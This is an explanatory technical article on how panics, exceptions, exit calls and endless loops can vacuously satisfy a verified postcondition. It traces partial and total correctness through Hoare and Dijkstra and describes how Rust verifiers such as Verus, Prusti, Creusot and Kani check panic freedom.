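# Panics, exceptions and exit calls as ways to satisfy a verified postcondition without returning a result

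## Ways a program can stop without returning a result

Program verification means proving mathematically, rather than testing, that a program does what its author intended. The author first writes the intention as a specification, in a notation precise enough for a machine to check. A routine's specification has two main parts. The precondition is what must be true when other code calls the routine, for instance that a number is not negative. The postcondition is what must be true of the result and the program's memory when the routine returns.

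The pairing goes back to 1969, when computer scientist Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* used P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. Hoare proved a small division routine correct by hand, which took twelve lines for four assignments and a loop, and admitted that the proof was tedious. Today a program called a verifier does most of that work. It turns code and specification into proof obligations, which are logical formulas that must all be true for the code to meet its specification, and passes them to an automatic theorem prover.

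Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both mark preconditions with the keyword `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. In an example from Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a function multiplies an 8-bit number by eight through three additions. The 8-bit type holds only −128 to 127, so Verus reports a possible overflow until the precondition limits the argument to the range from −16 to 15. Verus then accepts a call with 10 and rejects a call with 20. For any routine, the caller must prove the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition, while the body may rely on the precondition and must establish the postcondition.

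Dafny's introductory guide requires the postcondition to hold on every call and at "every possible return point", including the implicit one at the end of the body. A routine with no reachable return point meets that requirement automatically, because any claim about every member of an empty collection is true. For example, if a mailbox is empty, it is true both that every letter in it has a stamp and that every letter in it lacks one. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it applies to if-then statements too. The guide's example is the condition that if x is at least zero then y equals x, which is true for every negative x, whatever y is.

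### A square root and a panic

Integer square root is a convenient test case. Given a whole number n of at least 0, the routine must return a whole number r such that r·r is at most n and n is less than (r+1)·(r+1). For n = 10 the answer is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. In Rust, with the contract in Verus' notation, an honest version looks like this:

```rust
fn isqrt(n: i64) -> (r: i64)
    requires
        0 <= n,
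    ensures
        r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1),
{
    let mut r: i64 = 0;
    while r + 1 <= n / (r + 1) {
        r = r + 1;
    }
    r
}
```

The loop increments r while the square of r+1 is at most n. It divides instead of squaring because a square near the top of the 64-bit range could overflow. To prove the body correct, a programmer would add a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass. The important one here is r·r ≤ n. When the loop ends, its test has failed, so n < (r+1)·(r+1). Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition.

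Now keep the contract and replace the body:

```rust
fn isqrt(n: i64) -> (r: i64)
    requires
        0 <= n,
    ensures
        r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1),
{
    panic!("no square root today")
}
```

In Rust, a function can call the `panic!` macro instead of returning a result. The macro stops the function and never produces a value, so the compiler accepts it where a value of any type is expected.

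A square root function that panics for every permitted n satisfies its postcondition at every return point, because it has no return points, but no caller will ever get a square root from it. A verifier that checks only the postcondition will accept the function. A verifier that also requires proof that execution cannot reach the panic must reject it. Verifiers commonly check more than the postcondition. Dafny, for example, also proves the absence of run-time errors such as out-of-range indexing and division by zero. Whether a deliberate stop counts as an error is a separate design decision.

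Satisfying a postcondition by never returning is a different problem from a weak specification, though the two are easy to confuse. The Dafny guide has an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero, so a body that always returns 0 satisfies it. A stronger postcondition fixes that. The square-root contract already allows exactly one r for each n, but the panicking body still satisfies it vacuously because it never returns. Strengthening the `ensures` clause would not rule out that body.

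### How a run can end

In the good case, a routine returns normally by reaching its end or a return statement and handing control back to the caller. Returning an error also counts as a normal return. Rust's *Unwinding* chapter describes four responses to problems, in order of severity. A routine uses the type `Option` when a value might reasonably be absent and `Result` when something goes wrong that the program can reasonably handle. A thread panics when the program cannot reasonably handle the problem, and the program aborts when the problem is catastrophic. `Option` and `Result` are ordinary return values, so a square-root routine that returned `None` for every input would still return normally, and its postcondition would apply to that answer.

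All the remaining endings are forms of abnormal termination, and they differ in how much of the program survives to notice.

**Panic or exception with unwinding.** Rust's *Panic* chapter describes a panic as a mechanism that prevents a function from returning normally after an error that the surrounding code typically can't recover from. Code can panic explicitly, as the square-root routine does, or the language itself can cause the panic. The Rust Book's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* gives the example of a program that reads position 99 of a three-element list, where there is no correct element to return.

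By default, a Rust panic unwinds, exiting the active calls one by one and running each call's clean-up code until it reaches a point of recovery. C++ exceptions travel up the calls in the same way. Rust has two recovery points. The first is `catch_unwind`, which a caller can wrap around code. According to Rust's *Function std::panic::catch_unwind* entry, it returns an ordinary result if the code finishes and an error value holding the cause if the code panics. The entry discourages using it for general error handling. The second is the edge of a thread. The comments in Rust's *std/thread/mod.rs* explain that an uncaught panic ends only its own thread, and that another thread can call `join` to wait for that thread to finish and receive either its value or the panic. If the program has discarded its handle on the thread, it cannot determine how the thread ended. An uncaught panic in the main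 thread ends the whole program with a non-zero exit code.

A program can call the panicking `isqrt`, catch the panic and keep running. The call to `isqrt` still never returned, so its postcondition guarantees nothing about the program's state when the recovery code runs.

An **immediate abort** ends the whole process. According to Rust's *Function abort* entry, no clean-up code runs on any thread, and the program may lose output still in its buffers. On Unix-like systems, the signal SIGABRT terminates the process, and the shell typically prints "Aborted". Only something outside the process, such as the shell or a parent program, can observe the abort.

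The same `panic!` line can unwind or abort, depending on a build setting that applies to every panic in the program. If the setting is abort, `catch_unwind` catches nothing. Someone reading the source of `isqrt` can tell that it will not return, but not whether its caller will keep running. A test program that runs many routines and records each panic as a failure would stop at the first panic under the abort setting.

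**Exit call.** An exit call ends the whole process and passes a number, the exit code, to the process that started it. Rust's *Function exit* gives the call the return type `!`, which marks a function that never returns. Clean-up code on the threads' stacks does not run, but exit handlers that the program has registered do. Because the call ends every thread, a routine on another thread that was properly computing its result may also fail to return.

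Unlike an abort, an exit call can look like success to anyone checking results from outside the program. By convention, an exit code of zero means success, so an `isqrt` whose body is `exit(0)` would signal success without computing anything. The code can also become zero by accident. Most Unix-like systems keep only the lowest eight bits of the exit code, so a Rust program that exits with code 256 shows 0 on Linux and 256 on Windows.

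Python's `sys.exit` raises the exception `SystemExit` to signal an intention to exit, according to *bpo-6634*, a correction to Python's documentation. The process ends only if the call came from the main thread and nothing catches the exception. With no argument, the exit status defaults to zero.

A program can also stop because it runs out of memory or stack space. When a memory request fails in a Rust program that uses the standard library, the `handle_alloc_error` function prints a message and aborts the process by default. Programs can configure a different response, and future versions of Rust may panic instead, which would let programs catch the failure in builds that unwind on panic.

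Deep recursion can fill the stack, the memory that holds the active calls. On Unix-like systems, the code in Rust's *std/sys/pal/unix/stack_overflow.rs* detects when a thread has run into the guard area at the end of its stack, prints a message and aborts, so `catch_unwind` cannot catch the overflow. A new Rust thread usually gets a 2 MiB stack on the main platforms. A recursive `isqrt` that made one nested call per candidate would need about three billion calls for the largest 64-bit n, and would overflow the stack long before it reached the answer unless the compiler turned the recursion into a loop. A proof that the arithmetic and calls are correct does not cover this kind of stop unless it also accounts for the size of the stack.

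The remaining way not to return is to loop forever. The sample panic handler in Rust's reference, written for programs without the standard library, does this after logging its message.

### Partial and total correctness

Manna and Pnueli, in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, call a program partially correct if it produces correct results whenever it terminates, and totally correct if it terminates and does what it should. For a routine, partial correctness means that if it returns, the postcondition holds. Total correctness, in the sense a user would want, means that the routine returns on every permitted input and that the postcondition then holds. The panicking `isqrt` is partially correct, but it is not totally correct in that sense because it never returns.

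Hoare stated that his 1969 rules prove only partial correctness. The notation P {Q} R carries the proviso that the program "successfully terminates", and a program may fail to do so because of an infinite loop or because it hits a limit of the machine, such as the range of its numbers, the size of its storage or a time limit. Hoare thought it worth proving the absence of infinite loops. For the machine limits, he suggested proving the conditional claim and leaving the implementation to warn the user when it has to abandon a run. That approach was sensible for a program that stops because it ran out of storage, but it fits less well when the programmer chose to make the program stop.

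The word "total" also needs care because "terminates" can mean either "returns successfully", as in Hoare's proviso, or merely "does not run forever". Many descriptions of total correctness use the weaker meaning, which a panic, an abort and an exit call all satisfy because they end the run. The panicking `isqrt` has no loop or recursion, so it passes a check for endless running, and a tool that combined such a check with the postcondition alone could label it totally correct.

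## Why a postcondition says nothing about a run that does not return

A verifier that checks only the postcondition makes no logical mistake when it accepts the panicking `isqrt`. The argument has three steps:

1. A postcondition is a claim about the state at the points where a routine returns, so the obligation to prove it arises only at those points.
2. A body that can never reach a return point therefore leaves nothing to prove about the postcondition.
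3. Such a body satisfies every postcondition, including `false`, which no state satisfies.

Verifiers check a postcondition at the point where a procedure returns normally. *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language* (Gladshtein and Leino, 2026) describes B3, a small language into which a verifier can translate a program before generating proof obligations. For a procedure with precondition `req`, body `S` and postcondition `ens`, B3's generator processes `assume req; S; check ens` in order, keeping a context of the facts known so far. An `assume` adds a fact to the context, and a `check` produces the obligation to prove that its condition follows from the context. The check of the postcondition comes after the body, and every normal return leads to it.

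A body that does not return leaves either nothing to prove or an obligation that is trivially true. For an endless loop with an empty body, B3's generator produces no obligations. If the translation turns a panic into `assume false`, the generator still reaches the final check, but the context contains `false`. The obligation is then "false implies the postcondition", which is true for any postcondition.

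Whether a routine verifies also depends on the postconditions of the routines it calls. At each call, B3 checks the callee's precondition and then continues from an arbitrary state that satisfies the callee's postcondition, without looking at the callee's body. Suppose `isqrt` calls a helper `give_up`, which always panics, and then returns 0. If `give_up` has no postcondition, the verifier must allow for the call returning, and it rejects the answer 0 for n = 10. If `give_up` has the postcondition `false`, no state satisfies it, so the verifier has no run to check after the call and accepts `isqrt`. This reasoning is sound because the call never returns. But the `false` postcondition also makes the contract of every routine that always calls `give_up` vacuous.

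A good verifier also requires a proof that the program never panics. Several Rust verifiers do this, and a translation to B3 can get the same effect by turning a panic into `check false`. The verifier can prove that check only where the facts known at that point contradict each other, which means that no run reaches it. The panicking `isqrt` therefore fails verification.

However, the verifier still rejects the body at the same line if the `ensures` clause is deleted, so the failure is unrelated to square roots. The reply is right about those tools, but the protection comes from an obligation separate from the postcondition. A tool's designers have to decide which ways of stopping create such an obligation.

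### Hoare's proviso

Hoare's 1969 rules guarantee a postcondition only if the program successfully terminates, and this condition matters even in his worked example, a division routine. The routine repeatedly subtracts y from x until the remainder r is less than y, and counts the subtractions in q. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that x = r + y·q and r < y on completion.

If y is 0, each subtraction leaves r unchanged, so the loop never ends. The postcondition then requires r < 0, which is impossible because every variable in the example is a non-negative integer. The proof is still correct, because no run finishes in a state that violates the postcondition.

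Hoare's rule for loops shows how this happens. If each pass preserves a condition P whenever the loop condition B holds, then P is true and B is false when the loop finishes. Suppose a loop's condition is always `true` and its body changes nothing. The rule gives the postcondition "`true` is false", which is equivalent to `false`. Another of Hoare's rules allows a postcondition to be replaced with anything it implies. Because `false` implies everything, this loop can be proved to satisfy any postcondition, even though it never returns.

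The proviso covers crashes as well as loops. Hoare's axioms for arithmetic are compatible with several treatments of overflow. Under one of these, strict interpretation, an overflowing operation has no result and the program never completes. Hoare thought the axioms could fairly easily be adapted so that nobody could use them to predict the "results" of a program that does not finish, but every proof would then depend on details of the machine, such as its size, speed and range of numbers.

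### Weakest preconditions, strict and liberal

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, required a precondition to guarantee termination as well as the postcondition. The weakest precondition of a program S for a postcondition Q, written wp(S, Q), is true of exactly those starting states from which S is certain to terminate properly in a state satisfying Q. "Weakest" means that it admits as many starting states as possible. Dijkstra described Hoare's preconditions, by contrast, as enough to prevent a wrong result but not to ensure termination.

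Under this definition, wp(S, `false`) is `false` for every program S, which Dijkstra called the Law of the Excluded Miracle. No final state satisfies `false`, so no starting state can guarantee reaching one. The argument therefore fails at the step where a body satisfies `false`.

Dijkstra's half-finished program for the maximum of x and y never gives a wrong maximum, but sometimes it gives none. Its single branch sets m to x when x ≥ y, and the program aborts when no branch applies. Its weakest precondition for the postcondition "m is the maximum" is therefore x ≥ y, so it is not yet a solution, and Dijkstra adds the missing branch.

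In *The characterization of semantics* (1976), Dijkstra calls the looser notion a "safe pre-condition". A starting condition is safe for Q if S cannot reach a final state that violates Q. Dijkstra warned that the two negations, "cannot" and "violates", do not cancel, because a state also counts as safe when S reaches no final state at all, whether it runs forever or gets stuck. The weakest such condition is now called the weakest liberal precondition, wlp(S, Q).

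Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, gives the rules for two statements that verifiers use internally. If E is true, `assert E` and `assume E` both do nothing. If E is false, `assert E` goes wrong, while `assume E` blocks, meaning that the run drops out of consideration as though it had never begun. Adding a statement `halt`, which stops the program without returning, gives this table:

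| Statement | wp for postcondition Q | wlp for postcondition Q |
|---|---|---|
| `assert E` | E and Q | E implies Q |
| `assume E` | E implies Q | E implies Q |
| `halt` | `false` | `true` |

The row for `halt` agrees with a published specification of C++'s `abort` function in *Examples of Liberal Specification*, part of the manual for the specification language Larch/C++. It has two clauses. One states that no call to `abort` is guaranteed to terminate normally. The other states that if a call did terminate normally, `false` would hold. (The name `halt` can mislead here. In the flowcharts of Floyd (1967) the condition for a halt command is also always true, but there the command marks the ordinary end of the program.)

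`halt` has the same two entries as `assert false`, so a verifier can treat a panic as an assertion that always fails. If it models the panic as `assume false` instead, even the strict wp is `true` for every Q. The Larch/C++ manual specifies a function with that behaviour, calls it `miracle`, and says it cannot be implemented in C++. So a tool that uses weakest preconditions throughout can still accept the panicking `isqrt` if it wrongly translates the panic as `assume false`.

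### The square root under both definitions

Verifying a body against the square-root postcondition, Post, means showing that the precondition 0 ≤ n implies the body's weakest precondition for Post. For the panicking body, the liberal version of that weakest precondition is `true`, so the implication always holds. The strict version is `false`, so the implication fails for every permitted n.

A more realistic body panics only for some inputs. Suppose it panics for n > 100 and otherwise runs the correct loop. The liberal condition holds, because it requires nothing when n > 100 and the loop is correct for smaller n. The strict condition is n ≤ 100, so the proof fails unless the author adds that restriction to the precondition, where callers can see it. This routine can return, so it would not satisfy the postcondition `false`, but its postcondition still guarantees nothing for n > 100. A postcondition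 can therefore be vacuous for some runs of a routine that returns on others.

A third body doesn't compute a square root at all:

```rust
{
    let r: i64 = 3;
    if !(r * r <= n && n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)) {
        panic!("wrong guess");
    }
    r
}
```

The program guesses 3, tests the guess and panics if it is wrong. The test behaves like `assert Post`, and the liberal rule turns it into "Post implies Post", which is always true. Under the strict rule the condition is 9 ≤ n < 16, the seven inputs for which 3 is the right answer. The same trick works under the liberal rule for any postcondition that a program can test at run time.

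The two notions fit together in an equation that Leino uses:

wp(S, Q) = wp(S, `true`) and wlp(S, Q)

The first part, wp(S, `true`), holds when S is certain to terminate normally, whatever it returns, because every state satisfies `true`. The second part holds when any answer S does return is right. Dijkstra valued this separation because it lets a programmer prove each part without thinking about the other. For the panicking `isqrt`, the first part is false and the second is true, so a proof of the second part alone is valid but does not guarantee that `isqrt` returns a square root.

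### Three readings of the same triple

People use the notation P {S} Q, often called a Hoare triple, for claims of different strength. The weakest, Hoare's partial correctness, requires Q to be true only when S returns normally. A stronger one also forbids faults, such as a failed assertion, but still allows S to run forever. The strongest, Dijkstra's definition, requires every run from a permitted state to return normally with Q true.

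| What the triple requires | Body that panics | Body that loops forever |
|---|---|---|
| Q at normal returns only | accepted | accepted |
| Q at normal returns, and no faults | rejected | accepted |
| Every run returns normally with Q | rejected | rejected |
| Q at normal returns, plus a check against endless running | accepted | rejected |

The two rejections in the "panics" column assume that the tool counts a panic as a fault.

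B3's definition of correctness deliberately forbids faults and allows endless loops. Gladshtein and Leino define a loop as correct if one pass followed by the same loop is correct. For a loop with an empty body, this amounts to "the loop is correct if the loop is correct". Under an inductive definition, a claim holds only if a finite chain of steps establishes it, so the empty loop would not count as correct. Under a coinductive definition, a claim also holds if its chain of steps continues forever without failing. They chose the coinductive definition because their generator produces no obligations for the empty loop, and their soundness theorem would otherwise be false. This choice does not affect a failing `check`. The rule for `check` requires its condition to be true, so a run that reaches a false condition has no acceptable set of final states.

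The last row of the table is the weak sense of total correctness. Tools usually rule out endless running with a termination measure, which Dijkstra called a variant function. This is a whole-number expression that never goes below zero and gets smaller on every pass through a loop, so the loop can't run forever. For the honest `isqrt`, n − r works because it starts at n, drops by one on each pass and never becomes negative.

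A termination measure doesn't exclude panics, and a panic can even make the termination proof easier. If a loop's condition is always true but its body starts with a panic, the constant 7 works as the measure. The proof must show that the measure is smaller at the end of each pass, and no pass reaches its end. This requirement is a postcondition on one pass of the loop, so a panic satisfies it vacuously, as it would any other postcondition. Dijkstra's version avoids this by also requiring each pass to terminate properly. A tool that adds a measure to liberal reasoning lacks that protection.

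### A second postcondition for exceptions

The readings above do not treat an exception that a caller can catch as a separate outcome. In *Java Program Verification via a Hoare Logic with Abrupt Termination*, Huisman and Jacobs note that the traditional semantics behind Hoare logic distinguishes only termination from non-termination. They extend it to cover abrupt endings such as exceptions.

Leino handles exceptions by giving each statement two postconditions. The strict condition wp(S, Q, R) holds in states from which S cannot go wrong and must end either normally with Q true or exceptionally with R true. Some programming languages have contract syntax for R, the exceptional postcondition. The statement `raise` always ends exceptionally and changes nothing, so its weakest precondition is R. In the sequence S; T, statement T runs only if S ends normally, while a handler for S runs only if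 S ends exceptionally.

If a panic counts as an exception, the panicking `isqrt` now satisfies its contract exactly when 0 ≤ n implies R. Setting R to `false` forbids exceptions, so the verifier rejects the body. Setting R to `true` allows the routine to raise an exception on any input, so the verifier accepts it. With R set to n > 100, the body that panics only when n is above 100 passes, and the one that always panics fails. In each case Q still constrains only normal returns, but the contract now also specifies when the routine may raise an exception, and a caller can read that condition.

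Suppose the body raises an exception and a handler inside `isqrt` catches it, sets r to 0 and returns. The postcondition Q applies again because this is a normal return. 0 must therefore be the correct square root, so the weakest precondition shrinks to n = 0.

An abort or an exit call that ends the process immediately reaches neither the normal exit nor the exceptional one. With liberal reasoning, it therefore satisfies both postconditions vacuously, even if both are `false`. Adding a postcondition for the exceptional exit helps only with stops that the tool models as exceptions.

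### Non-failure in the seL4 proofs

The seL4 proofs explicitly use the weakest reading of a postcondition and add the missing guarantee as a separate theorem. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*, by Cock, Klein and Sewell, describes a proof that a detailed executable model of the kernel, about 7,500 lines long, correctly implements a more abstract specification of about 3,000 lines. The proof takes about 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

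In these models an operation maps a starting state to a set of possible outcomes and a failure flag. Each outcome consists of a return value and a new state. The operation `fail` produces an empty set of outcomes and sets the flag to true. Cock and colleagues use it for catastrophic failures such as a kernel panic.

The flag is necessary because an operation may have several possible paths. The model takes the union of their outcomes, and a failing path adds nothing to that union because its set of outcomes is empty. The outcomes alone could show that some path succeeded, but not that every path did.

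The triple {P} f {Q} means only that, for every starting state satisfying P, every outcome of f satisfies Q. If f is `fail`, there are no outcomes, so the triple holds for any Q. The library's documentation, reproduced in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory NonDetMonad*, calls such a triple "trivially valid" and warns that an assertion in the program therefore "allows us to assume" its condition instead of requiring a proof of it.

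A second definition, `no_fail P f`, means that f leaves the flag false from every starting state satisfying P. The library also has a combined triple, written with an exclamation mark after the postcondition, which requires both the ordinary triple and `no_fail`. A square root that consists of `fail` would satisfy the ordinary triple but not the combined one. Proofcraft's *Nondet_No_Fail* (2023), a later version of the non-failure theory, includes rules that establish non-failure for `fail` only under the precondition `false`, and for an assertion under the asserted condition. These preconditions match the table's strict column for `halt` and `assert`.

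The two proofs are separate but depend on each other. To show that f followed by g does not fail, one must show that f does not fail and that g does not fail in any state f can leave behind. An ordinary triple about f describes those states.

Cock and colleagues avoided some of this work by comparing the two models in a way that requires the abstract model to be able to fail if the detailed one can. Once they show that the abstract model never fails, it follows that the detailed model never fails either. They say that the proof includes showing that kernel panics never happen.

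A proof of non-failure also rules out more than deliberate panics. Lecture slides from Data61, an Australian research organisation, show C code modelled in the same style, with guards that fail on an invalid pointer, a division by zero or a signed overflow. The library's definition of a while loop also sets the failure flag if the loop runs forever, so a non-failure proof rules out endless loops there.

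Under Proofcraft's rules, throwing an exception counts as non-failing for every precondition, because the library treats an exception as a kind of outcome. Ruling exceptions out requires the library's triple with two postconditions, where the one for exceptions is set to `false`.

Even the combined triple leaves a small gap, because it can hold for an operation that has no outcomes. The library has an operation that picks an element from a set. If the set is empty, the operation produces no outcomes but leaves the flag false, so the combined triple holds with any postcondition, much as `assume false` passes under the strict rules. A message to the seL4 developers' mailing list, *Proving there exists a valid execution of a function*, describes a practical consequence. The sender had proved combined triples about C code but had trouble extracting an actual resulting state from them. That requires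 a further proof that the set of outcomes is not empty.

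## Panic freedom and which Rust verifiers prove it

A routine is panic-free if it never panics when started in a state that satisfies its precondition. Panic freedom is only one part of total correctness. A square-root routine that returns 0 for every input is panic-free, and so is one that loops forever or ends the process with an exit call.

According to *To panic or not to panic*, Rust has no feature that shows whether calling a function can cause a panic, and the standard library and many other libraries are written on the assumption that panicking is acceptable. A verifier therefore has to find every place where the code could panic and prove that no permitted run panics there.

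### What there is to prove

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists common causes of panics in its Rust guide. Most of them correspond to a simple condition:

| Code | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|
| `a + b`, `a - b`, `a * b` | the exact result fits the integer type |
| `a / b`, `a % b` | b is not 0 |
| `a << k`, `a >> k` | k is less than the number of bits in a |
| `v[i]` | i is less than the length of v |
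| `x.unwrap()`, `x.expect(..)` | x holds a value, not `None` or an error |
| `assert!(c)` | c is true |
| `panic!(..)`, `unreachable!()` | no run reaches this line |

The row for shifts is not on ANSSI's list, but it matters in an example below. `unwrap` takes the value out of an `Option` or a `Result`. If there is no value, it calls `panic!`, as Rust's *Macro panic* explains. ANSSI also lists large allocations and text formatting with `format!`.

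Rust's debug builds panic when an integer overflows, while release builds wrap the number around by default. Verifiers usually treat overflow as an error in both cases, because programmers rarely intend a number to wrap around.

The honest `isqrt` has no explicit panic, but its loop test computes r + 1 and divides n by it, so the verifier must prove that r + 1 fits in 64 bits and is not 0. The invariant r·r ≤ n rules out overflow, because n is at most 2⁶³ − 1 and so r is at most 3,037,000,499. But the invariant also allows r = −1, which would make the divisor 0. The programmer therefore has to add 0 ≤ r to the invariant, even though the function never returns a negative r.

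### A panic routine that nobody may call

A tool can get the effect of translating a panic as `check false` without any special logic. Its library provides a panic routine whose precondition is `false`, and the ordinary rule for calls does the rest. Suppose that `stop` is such a routine and that `isqrt` begins like this:

```rust
if n < 0 {
    stop()
}
```

At the call, the verifier must prove `false` from the precondition of `isqrt`, 0 ≤ n, and the `if` condition, n < 0. These contradict each other, so the verifier accepts the call. If the condition were n > 100, the two would be consistent, and the verifier would report an error.

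This is the reverse of the helper `give_up`, which had `false` as its postcondition. If the precondition of `isqrt` contradicts itself, every call to `stop` passes verification, but the proof of panic freedom covers no inputs. Finding that mistake requires a separate reachability check.

Verus uses this technique in its standard library, vstd. In Verus' *vstd 0.0.0-2025-11-05-1950* (2025), a routine named `unreached` has the precondition `false` and a body that panics. The library also has a panic macro, `vpanic!`, which calls a routine with the precondition `allow_panic()`. That condition is `false` unless the programmer turns on a build option of the same name. According to a comment in the code, developers may still write panics, but verification should show that they are unreachable. The option is still off by default in Verus' *vstd 0.0.0-2026-06-14-0213* (2026). Turning it on makes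 the precondition `true`, so a reachable `vpanic!` no longer causes an error. Whether a Verus proof rules out reachable `vpanic!` calls therefore depends on the build options as well as the source.

With the default settings, Verus should reject an `isqrt` that calls a bare `panic!` and report an unsupported function. According to another comment in Verus, the macro may call an internal function, `panic_fmt`, whose argument has a private type that Verus cannot support. Verus reports a library function as unsupported when it has no specification for it. If `isqrt` calls `vpanic!` instead, it still fails with these settings, because Verus cannot prove `false` from 0 ≤ n.

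Verus' *vstd 0.0.0-2026-04-20-1748* (2026) also gives indexing a precondition that the index is in range, so Verus reports a possible out-of-range access as an error on the line where it occurs.

### When a Verus function may unwind

The precondition on the panic routine limits what a function's body may do. A separate clause, the unwinding signature, states what the function's callers may assume. The feature is fairly new: Verus' *Supported Rust Features* (2024) still listed unwinding as unsupported. Verus' *Unwinding signature* describes three forms:

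- With no signature, the function may unwind.
- With `no_unwind`, it may not.
- With `no_unwind when` and a condition on the arguments, it may not unwind if the condition holds.

Verus rules out common causes of unwinding, such as integer overflow, even in a function that has no unwinding signature. Such a function may be unable to panic in practice, but its callers can't rely on that. The signature is most informative for functions that Verus does not verify. In vstd, for example, the standard `swap` function has `no_unwind`, while the function that turns a value into an iterator has no signature, so a caller must allow for it unwinding.

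Verus' documentation illustrates the conditional form with a function that returns the element at position i:

```rust
fn get(&self, i: usize) -> (item: T)
    ensures
        i < self.len(),
        item == self[i],
    no_unwind when i < self.len()
```

If i is in range, the last line forbids unwinding. If i is out of range, the first `ensures` line is false, so the function can't return normally without violating its postcondition. The documentation concludes that it must unwind, but the postcondition excludes only a normal return, so ending the process would also satisfy it. Still, the contract deliberately uses vacuous satisfaction.

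The version of `isqrt` that panics only for n > 100 could have the clause `no_unwind when n <= 100`, which would guarantee that a call with n = 10 does not unwind. SPARK and Move, two other languages with verifiers, have comparable contract clauses for exceptions and aborts.

Verus forbids unwinding while an invariant is open. An invariant here is a condition on shared data that other code may rely on, such as a counter being equal to the number of items in a queue. A thread can open the invariant, break it briefly while it adds an item and updates the counter, and then close it. If the thread panicked between those two steps, another thread or a caller that caught the panic could find a counter that doesn't match the queue. This problem is called exception safety. According to *Item 18*, it has been known since the 1990s to be extremely difficult and is one of the main reasons Google bans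 exceptions in its C++ code.

Verus also requires a type's `Drop` code to be `no_unwind`. Rust runs this clean-up code when a value goes out of scope, including during unwinding. Verus checks the requirement for verified `Drop` code, but the user is responsible for ensuring that unverified `Drop` code meets it.

All of this assumes that callers meet the preconditions, but only verified callers have to prove that they do. Verus' *Memory safety is conditional on verification* describes an indexing function that skips Rust's usual bounds check because its precondition already excludes bad positions. If ordinary Rust code calls it with a bad position, the result is undefined behaviour, which is worse than a panic because the program may continue with corrupted memory. Verus' `-V check-safe-api` flag checks whether outside code can call a library safely without meeting any conditions. For functions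 that do have conditions, the documentation suggests a wrapper that tests them at run time.

### Tools that demand panic freedom by default

Several other Rust verifiers treat every reachable panic as an error unless the user says otherwise. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust into the languages of proof assistants, and its translation into F* works this way. F* is a programming language whose types can include logical conditions, such as a range for a number. *Panic freedom*, Cryspen's tutorial for the F* translation, starts with a function that squares an 8-bit number between 0 and 255. The function has no contract, but F* rejects it because it can't prove that x·x fits in 8 bits. For example, the square of 16 is 256, which is too large.

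The tutorial gives two ways to fix this. The function can return an `Option`, with `None` for any x of 16 or more. F* then proves that no input causes a panic, but every caller must handle `None`. Alternatively, the programmer can add the precondition x < 16, which every verified caller must prove. Wrapping multiplication would also avoid the panic, but it would make the square of 16 equal to 0, and only a postcondition would reveal that mistake.

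Prusti also checks for panics by default. In Prusti's *Absence of panics*, a program that consists of `unreachable!()` produces an error that the statement "might be reachable". Prusti reports this error whenever it cannot prove that a statement is unreachable, even if no run would reach it. It accepts a program that sets `a` to 5 and panics only if `a` ≤ 0, because it can prove that the panic is unreachable. Users can turn off some checks, including the one for overflow. Prusti does not prove that programs terminate.

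Creusot checks for panics, overflows and failed assertions, and annotations let users prove more. In Creusot's *Quickstart*, a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n leads to five proof goals: two for the loop invariant, one for the postcondition, and one for overflow in each of the loop's two additions. A function that returns the first element of a slice needs the precondition that the slice is not empty.

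Creusot doesn't require functions to terminate by default. The guide demonstrates this with a function named `nonsense`, which is specified to return 42 but whose body is an endless loop followed by the number 1. Creusot accepts it because no run ever returns the 1. Adding the attribute `terminates` makes Creusot reject it. In the version the guide describes, however, functions with this attribute cannot contain loops, so the `isqrt` that actually computes the root would have to use recursion and could run out of stack for large n.

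Unlike these tools, Kani is a bounded model checker. It copies out the body of each loop up to a fixed number of times, turns the resulting program into one large logical formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks one of the checks. The user writes a harness, which looks like a unit test except that its inputs stand for every value of their type. Kani's default checks include overflow, division by zero, bad shifts, out-of-range indexing and `unwrap` on an empty value (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, *Kani*, 2026). Kani translates every panic into a failed assertion. The paper calls the resulting guarantee "partial correctness with panic safety", which corresponds to the middle reading of a Hoare triple, where the run has no faults and its result is correct if it returns.

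A bound on the loop could hide a panic that occurs only in a later pass. Kani therefore adds an assertion after the last copy that the loop has finished, which fails if the bound is too small. Delmas and colleagues illustrate this with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. For 64-bit numbers it needs at most 93 passes, so a bound of 94 covers every input, but the formula was so large that Kani did not finish within an hour. A loop contract avoids the copying by relying on a loop invariant that the user supplies. With one, Kani ran 202 checks in 0.54 seconds, although the postcondition it proved was only that the result is positive. `isqrt` would also need a loop contract, because its loop can run about three billion times.

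A loop contract does not prove that the loop finishes unless the user adds a decreasing measure, and Kani cannot currently prove termination for recursive functions. Kani's guarantee also excludes multithreaded programs, calls into other languages, and some rules about how unsafe Rust code may use pointers. It covers only the inputs the harness allows. Delmas and colleagues warn that a harness containing `assume(false)` makes any proof vacuous, so users need to review assumptions as carefully as code.

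Even so, Kani has found panics in production software. In Firecracker, the virtual machine monitor behind Amazon's Lambda service, it found that an untrusted guest could cause a panic on boot by placing a queue at a certain address. In the time library Hifitime, it found a panic on taking the absolute value of the smallest 64-bit integer, which has no positive counterpart. These were among eleven bugs in four projects that testing had missed, and fuzzing, where it was tried, usually missed them too. Kani also runs on every change to a project that verifies Rust's standard library, where it checks more than 16,000 harnesses in about 69 minutes.

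### Tools that turn a panic into a value

hax can also translate Rust into Lean, a proof assistant, and there it demands nothing at first. A second Cryspen tutorial, Cryspen's *Panic freedom* for Lean, uses the same squaring function. Lean accepts the translation even though the function can panic. The translated function returns a value of a type called `RustM`, which can hold either a number or a panic, so a function that panics is an ordinary function with an unwelcome result.

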